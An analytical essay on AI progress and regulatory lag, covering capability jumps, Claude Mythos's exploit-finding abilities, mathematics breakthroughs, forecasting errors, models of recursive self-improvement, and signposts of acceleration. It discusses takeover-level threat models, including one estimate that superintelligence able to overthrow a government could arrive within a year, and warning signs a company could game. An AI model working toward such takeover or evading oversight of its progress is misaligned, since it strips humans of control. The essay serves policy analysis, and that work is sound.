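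Capability can also rise sharply with little change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that loss measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, therefore treats loss as a useful research tool but an incomplete basis for limits on AI development. A regulator that watched only one of these measures would have missed either o3's gain or the break in early 2026.

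Finally, a measure can rise perfectly smoothly and still cross a level at which serious harm becomes possible. Imagine that breaking into a certain kind of hospital network takes a skilled person 40 hours. A model with a 20-hour horizon would usually fail, but four months later, with a 40-hour horizon, it might succeed about half the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not have to wait that long. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance and the attempts are independent, 20 of them give an 88% chance of at least one success. (In practice a model often fails at the same task every time, so the real figure could be much lower.)

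Suppose a rule takes 24 months to come into force and is needed by the time the horizon reaches 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, officials must begin work when it is 3.7 hours. If it doubles every four months, they must begin when the best model can manage only 38-minute tasks, and they must persuade everyone else that such a model is a reason to act.

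## Have capabilities jumped before?

Sudden jumps have happened in the history of technology, but they are uncommon. The fullest count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). It examined 38 measures of progress, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic, for times when a measure jumped far ahead of its earlier trend.

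AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 units represents 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted only jumps of more than ten years, and classed those of at least 100 years as large.

Twenty of the 38 measures had at least one jump, but only 12 had one that was both large and clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of these large, clear jumps. Grace (2020), summarising the work for AI Impacts, counted five more events that caused clear jumps of 10 to 100 years of progress. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, represented roughly 2,000 years of progress in message speed, and nuclear weapons represented roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per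 weight of explosive.

These figures probably overstate how common jumps are. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with about ninety suggested examples of sudden change and mostly studied the ones that looked promising, so they treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound. The results also depend on which curve the researchers used for the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped eleven times when measured against steady growth, but never when measured against growth that speeds up as ships get bigger.

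Two of the measures concerned AI, and neither jumped. The rating of the best chess program was never more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition wasn't either in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main competition and started the current boom. However, AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with.

This gives regulators only limited reassurance, because AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. A two-year jump would not have counted, but it would be serious if a rule takes 24 months to change. Some jumps also began a faster trend. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductors by 140 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

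### The argument over gradual and sudden AI progress

AI researchers disagreed for years about which pattern to expect. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual progress. He reasoned that many companies compete to build anything profitable, so before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the world, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that already matters a great deal. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

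Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expected capabilities to jump when AI crossed certain thresholds. He argued that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans built a civilisation. On this view, AI might change the economy little until late in its development, and then a great deal at once. Christiano replied that evolution did not select for the ability to build technology, whereas AI companies are trying to produce useful machines at every step.

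Nuclear weapons fit both the sudden and gradual views of progress to some degree. They were a huge jump in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Its evidence on cost was weak.

The two also gave odds on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems from two companies did so in July 2025, which is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Even Christiano's gradual scenario is fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and a law reviewed every four years would be reviewed only once in that time.

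A narrower dispute concerned language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. In three-digit addition, for example, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose steeply beyond a certain size. This worried people because it suggested that nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

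Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. For example, testers had marked a sum as right only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the improvement looked smooth.

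Schaeffer and colleagues were largely right about the measurements. But an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to a regulator, since a break-in that needs five steps fails if the attacker gets only four right. Their work did show that officials might get some warning before an attacker could complete all five if they measured the steps separately.

### Was Claude Mythos a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected banks and other institutions, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company reported that engineers with no security training had asked the model overnight to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete, working attack by morning.

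Mythos represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. That put it four months ahead of trend, far short of the ten years AI Impacts required. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on a more general index from the research group Epoch AI. Todd suggested that Anthropic's index probably contains more programming and multi-step computer tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. A reader then pointed out that the outside estimates were Anthropic's own figures converted to Epoch's scale. Both results therefore come from the same measurements, so neither can confirm the other.

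Todd's suggestion of an unusually large training run has some support. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it was probably about five times larger. A company can't easily repeat such an increase every two months.

In a letter to the US government that June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models for the same work. They were asking the government to lift restrictions on Mythos, so they had a reason to play down its abilities. If they were right, several models were approaching the same threshold, and Mythos was the first the public noticed.

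The underlying measure most likely jumped only a little, while what it allowed people to do changed much more. An attack that an untrained person can order overnight sounds like an emergency in a way that being four months ahead of trend does not, though the steady trend would probably have reached that capability by the end of the summer.

### What the US government did about Mythos

The first warning about Anthropic's Mythos model came quickly, when the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called the heads of the largest US banks to an extraordinary meeting in April. But *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported in July that the Federal Reserve had lacked access to Mythos for at least three months. It could not use the model to test its own systems, while some of the institutions with access were already using it to patch theirs.

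The first formal action came about two months after the announcement, when President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, if their developers chose to take part. Ten days later the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching the models off for every customer.

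On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". On 23 June an official confirmed to the Associated Press that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems.

By 27 June the government had let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). In early July, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, was scanning government software with the model. This was probably the government's most useful application of the model, and it came three months after the announcement.

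This was fast for lawmaking, but the only binding step, the June directive, applied to one company, and the government partly undid it within weeks. In the two months between the April warning and the directive, Anthropic had finished Mythos 5 and released Fable 5, a limited version of it, to the public. The directive was therefore aimed at a newer generation of models than the warning.

The lag would have been longer if Anthropic had kept quiet. Officials could hold a meeting in April because the company had announced what its model could do and had chosen to limit access. If a company had secretly kept such a model for its own use, officials would not have known to warn the banks.

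### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

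This looks like the clearest jump of the year, but the scores alone can't establish that it was one. The designers choose games that people can solve and current AI systems can't, so scores on a new version of the test start near zero. A score near zero doesn't show how close a model is to solving its first game, so models might have been improving steadily for a year before March without gaining a point.

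Scores also depend heavily on the software a model runs with. Astra scored 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points more than on the standard setup. The tools around a model may therefore explain part of the difference between a low score and a high one, and developers can change those tools in days without any new training.

Scores on the test's predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, rose in a similar way but more slowly. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, and Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. The tests differ, and nobody knows how far the models initially were from being able to solve each one's tasks, so the faster rise on the newer test doesn't establish that progress has more than doubled in speed.

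In March the benchmark could not distinguish weak models from very weak ones, and by November one setup had achieved a perfect score. The benchmark was informative for less than eight months, so a regulator who checked it once a year could have missed the entire rise in scores.

### A third of the best-known open problems

In mathematics, AI began solving problems that people had failed to solve for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Of the top 300, 95 were solved in 2026, 88 of them by AI systems or people working with AI, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

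This is a jump by AI Impacts' measure. If mathematicians solved fewer than 32 of these problems in 34 years, then the models made more than 34 years of progress in six months. But several models produced the results over that period, so this looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a single event, at least until the easier problems on the list run out.

The models' underlying ability had been climbing for some time:

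- In mid-2025 they solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- In February 2026 they solved more than half of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had set as a challenge, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes.
- In May OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry that had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder.
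- In July, Fortune (2026) reported, Claude resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939.
- In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem of all.

Each step was harder than the last, but a count of famous problems solved would have stayed near zero through the first two. Epoch AI had also found that progress sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined, including one built from mathematics tests, and linked the change to reasoning models. So the count jumped largely because fast and fairly regular improvement had reached the level needed to solve open problems.

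The low cost of each attempt made the rise steeper. In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in one day, after posing about 4,000 to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten problems. That success rate would be poor for a mathematician who can work on only a few problems, but it gave hundreds of results to a company that could try thousands at once.

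OpenAI published its model's solutions to 372 problems on a single day in October, but it had been collecting them before then and chose when to publish. Anyone who tracks progress by counting public discoveries will therefore sometimes see a sudden jump when the progress happened earlier and more slowly.

### Where discoveries sped up

METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) looked for a wider acceleration, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the pace changed around January 2026. METR counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so it did not have to determine how much AI contributed to each.

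Reports of software flaws had risen sharply. The table gives some of METR's counts of publicly disclosed flaws.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Counted up to | 2026 reports that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 26 |

AI clearly drove much of the rise in security flaws found in cURL and OpenSSL, two pieces of free software that a large part of the internet relies on. Only a tiny share of the flaws found in Microsoft's software is credited to AI, although people who use AI don't always mention it. Part of the increase could also come from companies spending more to look for flaws because they fear what attackers might find.

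Attacks had not risen nearly as much. The security firm Vulncheck counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so this may change. But a regulator waiting for evidence of harm would have seen a mild increase while the ability to find flaws was growing rapidly.

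METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but had trouble measuring the change. Only three problems from five well-known lists had been solved with AI's help that year. The hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős gave a larger sample, but the recorded dates of their solutions are unreliable. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" on the main public list between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years before the list was updated.

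METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress. One of its seven records came from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Competitors had cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, but AI had made only five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the gain. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and nobody credited AI with any of the improvements.

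Another of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, changed within two months. It describes how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. METR noted that six human improvements since 2010 had lowered the record by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered the record to 2.25, and in November it published a proof that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

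Here the underlying measure itself jumped. The improvement equaled about 700 years of progress at the pace since 2010, or about 15 years at the average pace since 1969, when the record was 2.81. Both figures count as a jump by AI Impacts' definition, but the size of the jump depends heavily on which earlier trend is used.

METR offers several possible reasons why some fields sped up and others didn't. People may have spent more on AI in some fields, the work may suit AI better, or the records may be too poor to show a change. Companies may also keep discoveries secret, especially those that help them build better AI. Secrecy is the most troubling possibility for a regulator, because the public record could stay flat while progress speeds up. METR's later finding of faster progress inside Anthropic makes this more plausible.

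### Forecasters were too slow even without a jump

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

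| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
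| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most, but still did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach the high nineties until 2030. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most people expected little effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

Todd blames two mistakes for forecasting progress that was too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. Progress continued at the new pace. Todd also misread low scores. When a score grows by a constant percentage, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% on a test may be much closer to passing than it seems.

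Neither mistake involved a capability jump. The forecasters could see the trend, but most of them did not expect it to continue. A government that plans its reviews around expert opinion would have been late in 2026 for the same reason, even without a secret model or sudden breakthrough.

Company leaders' forecasts, once adjusted for delay, were more accurate over this period than the judgement of most independent experts. Todd calculates that anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 would have done pretty well. Regulators still have good reasons not to take their forecasts from the companies they regulate.

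## Could automated AI research make progress accelerate?

Automated AI research could make progress keep accelerating if each improvement in AI adds research capacity faster than the next improvement gets harder to find. Economists can state this condition exactly, but it holds under only some of their estimates.

The feedback begins when an AI model does part of a researcher's job and helps its developer improve AI software, which includes training methods, data and the tools around a model as well as code. With better software, the developer can run more copies of the model on the same chips or train a more capable one. These models then do more research, and the cycle repeats.

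Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is already handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. Full recursive self-improvement has not happened, and Anthropic does not consider it inevitable.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and the supply of chips then stopped growing. If progress still kept accelerating, they would call it a software intelligence explosion. In practice developers would keep buying chips, so the scenario is a deliberately hard test of whether AI improvements can speed up further AI research enough to sustain acceleration.

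The automated workforce could be very large, because training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train such a model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected many millions within a few years. But the first copies might be slow researchers. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

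### A workforce that doubles itself

In Eth and Davidson's first example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

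Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The first doubling takes two months, the second 1.5 and the third about 1.1, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, while the workforce doubles every time.

For real research, Eth and Davidson use a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort, E, is all the work ever done in the field, and software is proportional to E^r.

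To double the software, E must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The same is true of the next doubling, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, a figure Eth and Davidson chose mainly for illustration.

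| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Software growth after 6 months | Software growth after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 times | 46 times |
| 1 | The same | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 590 times | infinite (from month 9) |

These figures describe how much research the software can do on fixed chips, so they aren't comparable with growth in time horizons. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth, but nobody knows how far away they are.

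Even in the case where progress slows, it is fast at first. Eth and Davidson very roughly liken progress in the first year to the yearly pace in 2025 from better software and more chips combined. A regulator would face another year of progress at about that pace, starting with systems that can already do all AI research.

### What past research suggests about r

Nobody can yet observe r for fully automated research, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

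Their most relevant figure comes from Epoch AI's work on image recognition. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and if r is 2.4, each takes a third less time.

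Epoch's central estimates of r for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. This software is less like modern AI, but the estimates show how much r can vary.

Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r twice. They first raise it to between 1 and 4, because measures of efficiency miss many improvements made after a model's main training, as well as abilities that earlier systems lacked. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and the AI researchers in this scenario would not. Both adjustments are judgements, and either is large enough to move r across the threshold of 1.

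One estimate of the probability of a software intelligence explosion is 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, chips stay fixed and people don't intervene. This range seems about as precise as the evidence allows.

A common objection is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen across many industries, even as companies spent more on research. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work, as long as the capacity to do that work grows faster. The estimates of r already allow for rising difficulty. Computer chips have needed ever more research, yet Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the cost of computing power halved five to seven times for each doubling of research spending. (They think those figures may be somewhat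 too high.)

The objection is stronger as a prediction about the future, since r must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits. Eth and Davidson expect plenty of room for improvement before then. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and age 30, while developers in 2025 were training models with nearly 10^26. If AI could learn as efficiently as people, it would need about a hundredth as much computation. However, estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, and no one knows whether AI researchers could find a training method that efficient.

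### What if experiments need more chips?

Researchers also have to test their ideas, which in AI takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A company with a million AI researchers might not have enough computing power to run all their experiments.

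*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research effort as a combination of labour and computing power. The model depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, a company short of chips can compensate with more research labour, but when σ is below 1, adding researchers without more computing power soon contributes little.

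The difference is enormous. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in the formula, and the company's supply of chips stays the same:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | about 250,000 times |

With a σ of 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers could at most double the research effort. Progress would speed up once and then depend on the supply of chips. Even then, it would not be slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

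Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Two versions of their model gave conflicting results. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow as the leading models do.

If useful experiments stay the same size, better software reduces the compute each one needs. Doubling efficiency then doubles both the number of experiments and the number of researchers, so neither limits the other, even when σ is low. Eth and Davidson imagine software so efficient that anyone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. But if the leading model by then were a "GPT-12", researchers might learn very little from experiments on a model the size of GPT-3.

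Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before running the experiments, and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear.

Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Gundlach and others, who found that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Improvements reduced the computing power needed in the main stage of training by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. If much of the benefit appears only in large models, small experiments will not reveal it, and software gains will run out once the supply of chips stops growing.

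As Cunningham and colleagues suggest, that pattern may partly reflect which methods companies were looking for. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If chips were scarce and AI researchers were plentiful, they might look for different methods, though nobody knows whether they would find any.

Training time also limits how fast progress can accelerate, because a company can't use a better model for research until it has trained one, and the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, after a 30-fold gain, they could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

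If each training run takes k times as long as the one before, and k is less than 1, the total time for any number of runs stays below the length of the first run divided by 1 − k. With a two-month first run, that limit is 20 months if k is 0.9 and eight months if k is 0.75. Training time would therefore probably delay the acceleration without preventing it, and a regulator that takes 24 months to respond would be too late in both cases. But a company can't use the same gain both to shorten its runs and to improve capability, so it may not be able to keep r above 1 while its runs get shorter.

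### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Eth and Davidson's model starts when AI can do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues study the partial automation that exists today. They ask whether acceleration could be self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep speeding up AI progress even if companies added no more people or chips.

In their model, the strength of the feedback is the product of three quantities:

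- how much software improves when research effort increases, which is essentially r
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves

If the product is above 1, each gain in software leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, the further gains shrink toward zero.

For the first quantity, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because estimates suggest that software efficiency and the resources used for research both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use Epoch AI's capability index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To sustain the acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

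The second quantity is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain.

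At 9% per point, the three quantities multiply to about 0.6. An initial gain in software then leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large as the first, and a third 0.36 times as large as the first. If the strength of the feedback stays the same, all the gains, including the first, eventually add up to 2.5 times the original. A regulator could therefore face much faster progress without any self-sustaining acceleration.

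The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a fourfold gain on the tasks people do raises total research output less than fourfold, since research also needs computing power.

But an average over 16 points may not show a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gains would be 19% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. They note that in July 2026 OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding.

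In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe these figures as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They list several ways an acceleration could fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows what companies would need to measure, such as the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, which nobody outside the companies knows.

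The feedback could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. To an outside official, it could look just like the start of a much larger one.

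### Would gains in checkable work carry over?

AI learns fastest when software can check its answers, as in mathematics and much of programming. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving AI software but improves much less at most other work. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

At the start of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because he thinks automated research will fit so much progress into one year.

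Patel accepts that current AI is narrow, since it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit a podcast video. Still, GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at almost everything, and Patel thinks automated research could produce another improvement that large within a year.

Readers objected that AI research isn't really checkable, because the hard part is deciding what to measure. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods developed for narrow purposes have also spread to other uses before. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems.

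The history is good evidence that narrow work can have broad results, but less convincing evidence that AI could do such work alone, because people decided which narrow problems were worth solving and noticed when a method was useful elsewhere. Text prediction is also an imperfect guide to general ability, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. METR's staff have yet to find a model-designed evaluation useful.

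Another objection is that progress depends on data, which AI researchers can't simply think up. A study Patel paid for compared the text collections and model designs that developers used between 2019 and 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs. But most of the improvement in public data came from better filtering and from generating artificial text, which is the kind of work AI researchers do. Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. They think filtering may be a one-time gain, but companies may be able to keep producing the specialised data they use later in training, perhaps with AI's help.

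### From one in ten to better than even

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the better-known sceptics of a software-driven explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published on 27 November, Erdil put its probability at 10% to 20% over the next three years. Such an explosion would mean AI using a fixed pool of chips, and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, so much more efficiently that perhaps ten years of progress happened in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to justify a higher figure, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation.

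Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the probability above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will probably then speed up a great deal. That acceleration would soon remove today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people. His reply assumes that those weaknesses won't stop the acceleration first, and much of Erdil's doubt is about that assumption.

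Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual progress in 2018, is now closer to Kokotajlo's view. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates that, unless companies slow down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

Erdil's own view has moved too. In April 2025, Erdil and a colleague expected the change in 2045 or later, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). The direction of the shift is clear, although the forecasts don't cover exactly the same event.

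Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities matters less than it seems, because both are high enough that society needs a serious plan. I think this is right for regulation, since a one-in-five chance of acceleration within a few years makes the assumption of gradual progress risky to rely on, even if it will probably hold.

More evidence may not make the forecasts converge. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop for researchers, forecasters, officials and staff from AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

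The two groups also had different ideas about how AI research works, so both could explain the same results without changing their forecasts. Suppose a company announces next year that AI now writes all its code, yet its models are improving no faster than before. Someone who thinks research depends mostly on experiments would conclude that a lack of chips is holding the company back. Someone who thinks a few remaining human tasks are the obstacle would expect progress to surge as soon as AI can do those too.

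Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely one was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparations should begin now.

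## Which signs would warn of that acceleration?

Testing whether AI can solve research problems that are new to it would probably give the most useful warning. AI's share of coding and research tasks rises earlier, but it is a poor measure of how fast progress is. Overall capability growth is the easiest sign to understand, but it clearly speeds up only months after the acceleration begins.

A good signpost changes well before sustained acceleration begins and rarely changes for any other reason. It is also hard for a company to manipulate and easy for outsiders to see. No candidate meets all four criteria well. The table lists the signposts roughly from earliest to latest. Its grades are approximate judgements because nobody has been able to check these signposts against a full acceleration.

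| Signpost | Lead time | False alarms | Ease of gaming | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code and research tasks | Long, perhaps years | Very common | Easy | The company, and others if it publishes |
| Researchers' time, and spending on computing versus staff | Months to years | Common | Moderate | The company; outsiders can estimate spending |
| Success on unseen research problems | Probably months | Fairly rare | Hard, if outsiders hold the problems | Independent testers with access to the model |
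| Faster algorithmic progress | Short or none | Fairly common | Moderate | The company first, outsiders later |
| Faster overall capability growth | None | Common | Moderate | Anyone, for released models |
| Loss of human understanding | Uncertain | Common in review statistics, probably rarer in audits | Hard, if audits come at short notice | Auditors inside the company |

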